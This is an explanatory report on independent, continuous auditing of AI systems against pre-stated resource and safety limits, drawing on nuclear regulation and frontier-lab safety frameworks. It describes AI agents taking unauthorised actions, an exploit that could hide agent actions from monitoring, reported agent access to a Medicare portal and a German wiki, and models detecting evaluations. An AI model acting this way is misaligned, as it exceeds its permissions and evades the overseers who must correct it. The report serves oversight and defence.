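# Continuous monitoring of AI systems against projected limits by independent auditors

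## What it means to monitor an AI system against projected limits

Continuous monitoring against projected limits is a form of AI oversight in which a developer states in advance how many resources a system will use and how safely it will behave. Independent auditors then check that the system stays within those limits for as long as it runs. No developer does all of this today. Companies monitor their own systems, and outside evaluators test some models, usually once and before release. Most of the rest exists only as proposals.

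No standard text defines the phrase "projected limits". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the field's common terminology as nascent. The Australian government's *Statement 38* contains a similar idea. It requires agencies to track an AI system's performance and drift against pre-defined metrics, to watch its use of computing power, memory, storage and network, and to monitor its safety. A metric is only a quantity to watch, whereas a limit is a value that the quantity must not pass, and a projected limit also includes a reason for choosing that value.

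As a working definition, a projected limit is a bound on a system's resource use or behaviour that a developer derives from a forecast or a safety argument and states before the checking period begins. A resource limit bounds what the system consumes or can access, such as computing power, money, running time, parallel agents or networks. A safety limit bounds behaviour or capability, such as the rate of unauthorised actions. Developers state limits in advance because they could always pass if they set them after seeing the data. Since the limit is based on a forecast or a safety argument, crossing it shows that the developer's forecast was wrong and that it understood its system less well than it claimed, even if nobody was harmed.

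### The loop, followed through one example

The arrangement is a loop of six steps: project, set a limit, measure, compare, respond, and have an outsider verify each step. Suppose an AI developer wants to run 200 coding agents on its own codebase. Coding agents are AI systems that write, test and change software with little supervision. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

To make its projection, the developer runs 20 agents for two weeks. They cost about $40 a day each and together make 500,000 tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or query a service. Reviewers judge ten of these calls unauthorised, for instance because an agent opened a password file that its task did not require. The developer expects the full fleet to cost $8,000 a day and take two unauthorised actions per 100,000 calls.

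It then sets limits of $10,000 a day and five unauthorised actions per 100,000 calls in any week, which leave some room for busy days and forecast error. It writes both down before launch, along with the reasoning and the response a breach will trigger.

Measurement relies on telemetry, the records that a running system produces, such as action logs, tool calls and chip usage. Spending is easy to read from these records, but unauthorised actions are harder to identify because a person or a classifier has to decide whether each logged action exceeded the agent's permissions. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists other places where a developer can put monitors: the hardware and computing resources, the model's internal computations, and the reasoning steps that some systems write out before they answer.

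In the sixth week the developer moves the fleet to a new version of the model that is cheaper to run, and spending drops to $7,000 a day. That week the agents make 2.5 million calls, of which 175 are unauthorised, or seven per 100,000. Spending is within its limit but the rate of unauthorised calls is above its limit of five per 100,000, so a manager who checked only spending would report an improvement. Whether the higher rate reflects a real change or just a bad week is a statistical question. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) makes that question central to auditing. It proposes treating an audit as the continuous estimation of the risk that a system violates a stated constraint, with an intervention once the risk passes a threshold.

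As planned, the developer removes the agents' permission to change live systems, returns to the old model version and tells the auditor within a day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards fail, argues that detecting a hazard may leave it in place unless a person or mechanism has the authority to act on the warning. It also notes that enforced permissions and automatic containment can block some harmful actions without anyone having to identify each one. A payment cap on the computing account can stop the agents at $10,000 with no human involved, but no single control blocks all unauthorised actions, and the developer mostly learns of those after they happen. The developer needs a new projection before it tries the new version again, which restarts the monitoring cycle.

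An outside auditor checks every step. The auditor reruns the forecast from the pilot's records, confirms that the limits were set before the launch, and compares the number of agents in the logs with the number on the bill to make sure that none runs unrecorded. The auditor also labels a separate sample of actions, recalculates the weekly rate, and tests whether the agents have lost their permissions. Without such checks, the developer could meet its safety limit by narrowing what it counts as unauthorised. An outside auditor may still not be independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading the independence of audits, gives a grade of 0 when the outside testers rely on the same family of models as the company under audit and the company can still rewrite the logs.

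### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

These words overlap in ordinary use, which causes confusion in this field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation behind it. The two-week pilot was an evaluation in this sense. The paper defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, so that others can rely on those claims or know that the organisation meets a standard.

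Much published work on AI "audits" does not meet that bar. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, sets three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an examination of system-level risks. Most of the audits it reviewed lacked an external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that the work is more like evaluation than formal audit.

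"Monitoring" has an even looser meaning. Rao and colleagues use it for any measurement of a system in at least partial working use, whether or not the measurement is continuous. Brundage and colleagues tie continuous monitoring to audits, as a way to watch for changes that might overturn an earlier conclusion. Corporate auditing separates continuous monitoring from continuous auditing by who does the work. In *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, managers do the monitoring by continually reviewing whether their own controls work. Internal auditors do the auditing, which means assessing risks and controls on an ongoing basis and testing the managers' monitoring.

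That last division is the most useful for AI, with one change concerning independence. Continuous monitoring means measuring a system while it runs, at a pace that matches how fast it changes, and a developer can do this alone. Continuous auditing means independently checking, at the same pace, both the measurements and the claims the developer bases on them. The change is needed because the IIA's "three lines" of managers, risk and compliance staff, and internal auditors all work for the same organisation.

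All three lines carry out first-party checks, in which a developer examines itself. A second-party check comes from someone who deals with the developer, such as a corporate customer testing the agents it plans to buy. A third party has no stake in the result. An independent auditor is a third party that also chooses its own methods and controls its own conclusions. Brundage and colleagues hold that an internal audit department alone is too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

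Auditors who are more independent of a developer tend to have less access to its systems. Vadlamani and colleagues compare the usual kinds of auditor: internal teams can typically see everything, trusted third parties see part of the system under controlled conditions, and outside researchers can only send inputs and read outputs. The people best placed to notice that a system has exceeded a projected limit therefore often have the most reason to play it down. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff, are one very new attempt to combine access with independence.

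### Why a test made before release goes stale

In the coding example, the pilot was run honestly and its results were correct until week six. This is an example of drift, a change over time in a system, its configuration or its use that can make an earlier finding untrue.

A new model version can change the risk, but changes around the model are easier to overlook. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but the developer edits its standing instructions, relaxes a filter, connects a new tool, extends its memory or sends some users' requests to a different model. Any of these can alter the risk materially. For the coding agents, access to the company's payment system would matter more than many model updates, but a certificate that named only the model version would remain formally valid after that change.

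Users also adapt to a system's outputs and find uses for it that its designers did not plan. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, as an example of what can emerge only after release. They also point out that teachers and software developers use the same model for very different work, so an average over all users can hide problems in one group. Agents add another difficulty because their behaviour evolves over long tasks. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), a study of methods for checking AI systems against explicit rules, gives this as a reason why testing before deployment cannot be sufficient.

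A test can also mislead from the first day. Rao and colleagues note that developers run most pre-release tests in controlled settings, that a model can give different outputs to the same input, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. Repeating a test after every update prevents its results from going stale, but it doesn't correct a test that never resembled real use. In that case, the developer has to measure the system in actual use.

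Neither problem requires auditors to watch everything all the time. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change: a yearly or half-yearly review for governance and safety culture, a review after each major training run, release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for configuration and day-to-day behaviour. They also propose "live certification", in which an audit conclusion would lapse or drop a grade when the conditions behind it change. They concede that nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to trigger a fresh assessment. The threshold needs to be low enough to catch the payment system but high enough that auditors don't spend their time on every edited instruction. When they surveyed practice in December 2025, assessments were still one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders the access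 to reassess them.

### How much confidence an audit can give

An auditor's report that the coding fleet stayed within its limits can mean very different things depending on what the auditor was able to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences visible. The levels grade how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. At the upper levels, the audit covers the whole company, including systems that it uses only internally.

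| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable; early pilots done |
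| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; computing records; safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of models, training data, logs and relevant decisions | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Deception through compromised monitoring equipment or collusion; tampered hardware supply | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
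| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 includes no continuous monitoring. An auditor who spent three weeks with the coding agents before launch would have approved them and left by week six. AAL-2 includes a little, because auditors confirm that the company is running the model they examined, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the examined and deployed models. That check would have caught the switch to the new version if somebody had run it after the switch. An AAL-2 auditor could still miss a second fleet outside the sample.

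At AAL-3, monitoring becomes the auditors' main work. Automated tools track the models' behaviour, deployments and computing use, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. In compute accounting, they compare the computing power a developer had with the uses it declares, so a sizeable undeclared second fleet would show up as unexplained consumption. They also verify all material parts of the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. AAL-3 auditors assume that the monitoring equipment is sound, while AAL-4 auditors test it too, to a standard that AAL-4's proponents compare with the verification of arms control treaties.

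Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4, the levels that correspond to continuous auditing, are not yet technically and organisationally feasible. Elsewhere in the same work, they rate AAL-3 as at least very difficult and call only AAL-4 infeasible. The dates for both levels depend on significant investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out what they count as one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

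The cost figures are very uncertain, as their authors acknowledge. Several of those authors also work at organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations stand to gain work if companies take the advice. The figures still allow a rough comparison. At $8,000 a day, the coding fleet would cost about $2.9 million a year, so an AAL-3 engagement for that fleet alone could cost as much as the fleet. Spending on that scale makes more sense when one engagement covers everything a frontier developer builds and runs. Automation could lower the price, but Brundage and colleagues expect that rising stakes may lead auditors to spend more on their own computing power, cancelling the saving.

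## How limits are projected, written down and tied to a response

The limits on the coding fleet came from a measured baseline plus a margin. The developer counted two unauthorised actions per 100,000 calls in its pilot and set the limit at five, which is reasonable as long as later months resemble the pilot. A limit can also come from a claim in a safety case, a capability forecast or a legal threshold, and its source affects what a breach means.

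Nuclear engineers take limits from the safety case. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the analysis behind a plant's licence assumes a coolant pressure of at most 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the plant's limit is 1,325. An AI developer can do the same. Suppose it argues that its agents are safe because two reviewers read every flagged action on the same day, and two reviewers can read 300 a day. The limit is then 300 flagged actions a day. Above that, the reviewers can't read them all the same day, so the argument no longer matches how the company works, even if no harm results.

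A legal threshold marks where duties begin. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Legislators chose that number for all models, so a developer that tracks only the legal threshold has no projected limit of its own. Forecasts matter most for quantities the developer expects to grow, such as the abilities of new models.

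### The parts of a usable limit

A usable limit has six parts: a quantity, a value, a period, conditions of validity, an owner and a response. A single entry in the limits for reactor operators can include most of them. Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial study site still marked as a draft, lists a coolant pressure limit of 2,735 pounds per square inch that applies in five operating modes. If pressure passes the limit while the reactor is running or starting up, operators have one hour to bring the pressure back in range and the reactor to hot standby. In the other three modes, they have five minutes to lower the pressure.

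The coding fleet's limit on unauthorised actions needs the same detail. The quantity is the number of unauthorised tool calls per 100,000, counted using the written rules that reviewers follow to decide which calls are unauthorised. An outsider should be able to recompute it from the logs. The value is five and the period is a week. Changing the period would change the limit. The fleet makes 2.5 million calls a week, or about 15,000 an hour, so if the developer applied the same value hourly, a single unauthorised call would be a breach.

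The conditions of validity list what has to stay the same for the number to apply, here the model version, the connected tools, the permissions and the type of work. A broken condition can give earlier warning than the value does. In week six, the developer broke one by switching the fleet to a cheaper model, before reviewers had counted any actions by the new version. The owner is a named person with the authority to stop the fleet, and the response sets out what that person must do, by when, and what happens if nobody can be reached.

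### Layers of limits in a nuclear licence

With only one limit, harm may already be under way by the time a system passes it. The US regulation *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) addresses this by requiring several layers of limits in every reactor licence. The limits must follow from the plant's safety analysis. The applicant also submits a summary of the reasons for them, which is not part of the binding text.

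The rule uses "safety limit" only for the outermost bound, although the term can also mean any projected limit on an AI system's behaviour. The right-hand column below extends the invented coding example.

| Layer | What it sets for a reactor | Response for a reactor | Counterpart for the coding fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A bound on a process variable that protects a physical barrier against a release of radioactivity | Shut down, notify the NRC and find the cause; restart only with NRC authorisation | No agent connects to a machine outside the company; after a breach the fleet stops until an outside body agrees to a restart |
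| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which an automatic device acts, early enough to prevent a breach of the safety limit | If the device does not work as required, take appropriate action, which may include shutdown | A gateway cuts an agent's network access at its first attempt to reach an unapproved address |
| Limiting condition for operation | The lowest level of working equipment that safe operation requires | Shut down or follow a permitted remedy until the condition holds again | Two separate monitors and the permission switch work, and a person is on call; otherwise agents may read files but not change them |
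| Surveillance requirement | Tests, calibrations and inspections | A failed test can reveal that a limiting condition no longer holds | Staff plant fake violations every week to see whether the monitors catch them, and test the switch every month |

The automatic controls have to be set below the limit they protect. The payment cap on the coding fleet's account stops the agents at $10,000, which is the limit itself. If jobs already running can spend another $500 after the cut-off, the fleet could spend $10,500 that day, so the cap should be $9,500 or lower.

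Limiting conditions are the layer that AI developers would find least familiar, since they can stop a system that has done nothing wrong. The NRC generally requires all the redundant parts of a safety system to be operable, so that the plant can survive the failure of any one of them. A reactor with one of two backup systems out of order is still safe at that moment, but it has lost the protection that its safety analysis assumed. An AI fleet with a broken monitor is in a similar position, and its recorded rate of violations may also fall because violations go undetected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities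 affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

The rule also covers design features, meaning materials and arrangements that would significantly affect safety if altered. For the coding fleet these would include the list of connected tools, so linking the agents to the payment system would require a change to the licence. Newer reactor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations go further and limit the inventory of radioactive material that could escape in an analysed accident. This limit is close to a resource limit on AI. At its week-six pace the coding fleet makes about 7,400 calls in 30 minutes, so a developer that needs that long to stop it must be able to tolerate whatever those calls can do. Otherwise the developer has to respond faster or run fewer agents.

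### Projecting when a capability will reach its limit

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Suppose a developer's best model has a horizon of four hours. The developer's safety case relies on staff reviewing each agent's work every second working day, so it sets a limit of 16 hours, the longest stretch of work that could go unreviewed. The model's horizon would have to double twice to reach that limit.

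The date then depends on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196.5 days for its full series from 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. The developer would reach its limit in about 393, 262 or 177 days. All three projections use the same kind of measurement, but they differ by up to seven months because their trend lines start in different years.

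Changing the test also changes the projected date. METR's previous version of the measurement gave a doubling time of 165.3 days since 2023, which would put the limit 331 days away instead of 262. Dror Poleg reports METR's later fits as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 since 2023, a much smaller revision. Forecasters who know the field well also misjudge the pace of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who had joined METR found her predictions for software engineering "much too conservative" one month after making them. When she made them, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

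A developer that cannot know the doubling time can still decide how often to measure. Between two checks the horizon grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of days between them divided by the doubling time. Dividing the limit by that factor gives an action level, the highest reading at which it is safe to wait for the next check. For a 16-hour limit the action levels are:

| Days until the next check | Doubling every 88.6 days | Doubling every 130.8 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
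|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.7 hours | 13.6 hours | 14.4 hours |
| 91 | 7.9 hours | 9.9 hours | 11.6 hours |
| 182 | 3.9 hours | 6.1 hours | 8.4 hours |

On the fastest trend, a developer that measures twice a year should act at 3.9 hours, so the model in the example is too close to its limit to wait. With monthly checks, the developer could continue to 12.7 hours. Time needed to prepare safeguards also lowers the action level. If a new containment system takes 60 days to build, a developer that checks monthly must allow for 90 days of growth and act at 7.9 hours. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers that have not reached the frontier, uses "pre-hazard thresholds" in a similar way.

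According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reassess at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. Given METR's recent trends, that schedule would be too slow by itself. OpenAI must also revise a report if later training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk, and this requirement probably matters more than the schedule. METR's trend describes the doubling of time horizons across successive models. A single model's horizon jumps when the developer trains it further or gives it better tools, so each of those changes should prompt a measurement, with the six-month review as a backstop.

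The test also has to measure capabilities above the limit. METR notes that even its revised suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot complete. If a test cannot distinguish a time horizon of 16 hours from one of 30, the developer should set the limit within the range that the test can measure reliably.

### What developers have committed to in writing

Companies publish some of their limits in safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

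Their ideal framework begins with a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. The company then picks a measurable indicator of risk and pairs it with a measurable indicator of control. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold, or the company pauses. In the example above, the programme could continue at a 16-hour horizon if monitors caught, say, 99% of planted violations. Otherwise, the company would pause until they did.

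No company came close to this. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%. Even that company would reach only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes tolerances and thresholds, which would be its lowest score of the four parts. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Many reserved discretion over pausing with phrases such as "may consider", and several measured their risk relative to competitors, which would allow standards to fall together.

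The scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and their criteria build on an earlier framework that several of them had helped to write. The weakness they found in thresholds is still hard to dismiss, because it shows in the companies' own wording.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" one as opening unprecedented new routes. A system at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at Critical needs them during development as well. The responses are clear, but OpenAI decides when a model has met either definition. This is still better than having no threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after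 concluding that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. By then it was also rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so scores for the older text may no longer apply.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Writing down an exact number makes a violation easier to prove, so companies have a reason to stay vague unless the law also demands precision.

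OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level. They would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. The proposal specifies a quantity to measure and a response, but an auditor could not yet recompute the quantity, and the proposal does not settle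 how the thresholds would be enforced.

### Safety cases that change with the system

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about them in frontier AI as being at an early stage. Engineers usually write a safety case before deployment and rarely update it, which was an early difficulty because AI systems change every few weeks. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, borrowing from work on self-driving vehicles. They attached measurable indicators to a safety case's claims and suggested software that would check those claims against the current state of the system. When an indicator passed its threshold, the software would flag the related claim and the developer would revise the argument.

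For the coding fleet, the top claim might be that the agents are acceptably safe to run on live code. One supporting claim is that violations are rare enough for reviewers to handle, and its indicator is the weekly violation rate. When the rate rose to seven per 100,000, the system would have flagged that claim and every claim that depends on it, but not the argument about spending. This is quicker than rewriting the whole case, but it works only if the original argument was sound, because software can compare a claim with its indicator but can't establish whether the indicator was the right one.

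OpenAI took up safety cases in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its initial guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block progress when crossed. It also suggests storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can rewrite them, and setting up alerts that call a person on duty and automatically pause a run before it does harm. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

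In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the list, which includes recorded dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This affects what to set a limit on, because the number of completed violations depends on both the model and its safeguards. Counting attempts separately would show whether the model was getting worse while the safeguards still worked.

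By November OpenAI had gone beyond guidelines. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to the organisation whose argument they judge, so this is still first-party checking.

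### What a breach sets in motion

The mildest response is an alarm. Developers need a statistical rule for deciding when a bad reading should trigger one, and a deadline for dealing with it. In August 2026 OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. According to Help Net Security, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and automated investigators then examine suspicious cases. If an alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity.

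This rule is valuable because its default response to uncertainty is a pause rather than more discussion. It covers all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. After the August finding, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, so developers have to include it when they project their resource limits.

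A restriction removes the dangerous part of a system's access and leaves the rest running. OpenAI has combined restrictions with pauses. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of a long-running model in internal use that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The coding developer followed much the same process when it returned to an old model version. The OpenAI case also shows why a response plan needs a general clause for harmful behaviour that no existing limit covers.

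In August OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until it had moved them to environments that met its new security standard. Such a condition is better than a fixed number of days, which can run out before the fault is fixed, but it doesn't settle who decides whether the condition has been met. Lochbaum (2013) explains in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* that a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit cannot restart without formal authorisation from the NRC, which also keeps inspectors at the plants. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, it tightened its containment, had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October. Those steps were sensible, but OpenAI decided when to end the pause while also bearing its cost.

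The last internal consequence is that the audit's own certificate can lapse. Under the live certification that Brundage and colleagues propose, the coding fleet's certificate would have lapsed on the day of the model switch if it had listed the model version among its validity conditions. Customers would have known that the old finding no longer applied, even though nobody yet knew whether the new version was worse. The auditor could restore the certificate after checking a sample of the new version's actions. Customers would learn to ignore a certificate that lapsed often, so a sensible compromise is to let small changes lower its grade until the next scheduled check and have it lapse immediately only when the model, its tools or its permissions change.

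### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare portal

A breach that affects outsiders may also trigger a duty to tell a government. The EU's deadlines are in the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the EU's AI Office within two days of becoming aware of it (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

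California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

A case involving Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, shows how such deadlines work in practice. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after the discovery.

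A five-day deadline would have expired by 5 September even if OpenAI had made the discovery on the last day of August. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline only if it made the discovery on 26 August or later. This does not establish that OpenAI broke either set of rules. The EU code concerns reports to a European office, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a link to catastrophic risk, so access to a portal may fall outside it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* also finds that the EU code's criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear.

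Companies can use that uncertainty to stay silent. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but did not disclose it, and later said it was not a security incident. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that under the disclosure framework OpenAI adopted on 16 September, an incident can qualify without having caused harm. OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, but this trigger is better suited to a projected limit, because such a limit is meant to expose a wrong forecast before anyone is harmed.

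None of these deadlines would have shortened the longest delay in the Medicare case, the 44 to 74 days before OpenAI noticed the access. Both the European and Californian deadlines start running only when the developer knows about an incident, so poor monitoring gives a company more time. Record-keeping partly helps with this. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission wants providers to document information continuously, because early signs of an incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone recognises it.

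A projected limit can also require somebody to read the records, which are of little use otherwise. The coding fleet's developer could promise to search its logs for outside connections every day. Its auditor would then treat any connection that went unnoticed for more than a day as a breach of the detection limit, even if the agent had done no damage.

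## How the behaviour of a deployed system is measured

The usefulness of a limit of five unauthorised actions per 100,000 calls depends on how accurately the developer counts those actions. Suppose that in week six one of the coding agents opens a password file that its task does not require. That action must pass through capture, privacy filtering, automated classification, sampling, human review and reporting before it appears in the weekly rate, and it can be lost at any of these six steps.

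### From a log entry to a reported count

A gateway between the agents and the company's systems logs the actions that pass through it, with the time, the agent's identifier, the command and the result. The developer decides what the gateway records, and actions that take another route are not logged there. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to collect logs from systems spread across many machines. There is also no settled standard for agent identifiers, so an investigator may learn that an agent opened a file but not which agent it was.

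The developer removes personal and confidential data before outsiders see the entry. If its filter deletes the file's name, the entry shows only that an agent opened a file, and outsiders cannot tell that anything was wrong. Developers often have good reasons to filter, since the law may forbid them to share personal data without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even with names deleted, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify the person it worked for. One compromise is for the auditor to read complete records on the developer's premises and take away only counts.

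Next, a classifier, often another AI model, scores the entry and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The developer usually picks both the classifier and the threshold, and raising the threshold produces fewer flags even if the agents behave the same way. Vadlamani and colleagues accept that large audits need this kind of automated filtering but warn that it adds errors. They also ask who checks the AI model when it acts as the auditor.

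Reviewers can't read 2.5 million entries a week, so somebody has to choose a sample. A developer that chooses its own sample can leave out the teams or hours where trouble is likely. It is safer for the auditor to choose the sample, and only after the week has ended, when the developer can no longer adjust anything.

A human reviewer then compares the entry with the written rules. The developer usually employs the reviewers and writes the rules. Some cases are unclear. For example, the agent may have opened the password file while searching a folder for a setting it did need. Research that Rao and colleagues cite found that correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable. If the auditor's own reviewer labels some of the same entries, the auditor and the developer can at least measure how often they disagree.

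Finally, the developer divides the number of confirmed violations by the number of calls and reports the rate. Whether a system passes can depend on how the measure is defined, as in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US criminal courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly predicted reoffending. In reply, the tool's developer used the same data to argue that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk in every group.

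Even modest losses along this path can hide a breach. Suppose the 175 unauthorised calls in week six are the true total, but one in ten goes through a tool that the gateway doesn't record. The classifier catches 80% of the rest, and reviewers confirm 95% of those. The developer then counts about 120 violations, or 4.8 per 100,000 calls, and reports in good faith that it stayed within its limit of five, although the true rate is seven.

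An auditor who knows the three rates can correct for them. The whole path catches about 68.4% of violations, so a count of 120 implies that about 175 occurred. The auditor can plant violations to measure how many the classifier and the reviewers miss, but can find the unrecorded tool only by comparing the logs with a separate record, such as network traffic or the company's computing bill.

### The six categories in NIST AI 800-4

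Unauthorised actions are one of several things worth measuring. NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, sorts the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories. The coding-fleet examples below are invented.

| Category | Question | Example for the coding fleet | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of code changes that pass their tests | Drift is hard to detect; few agreed baselines or reliable correct answers |
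| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Outages and failed tool calls | Logs scattered across infrastructure; indirect costs such as human labour |
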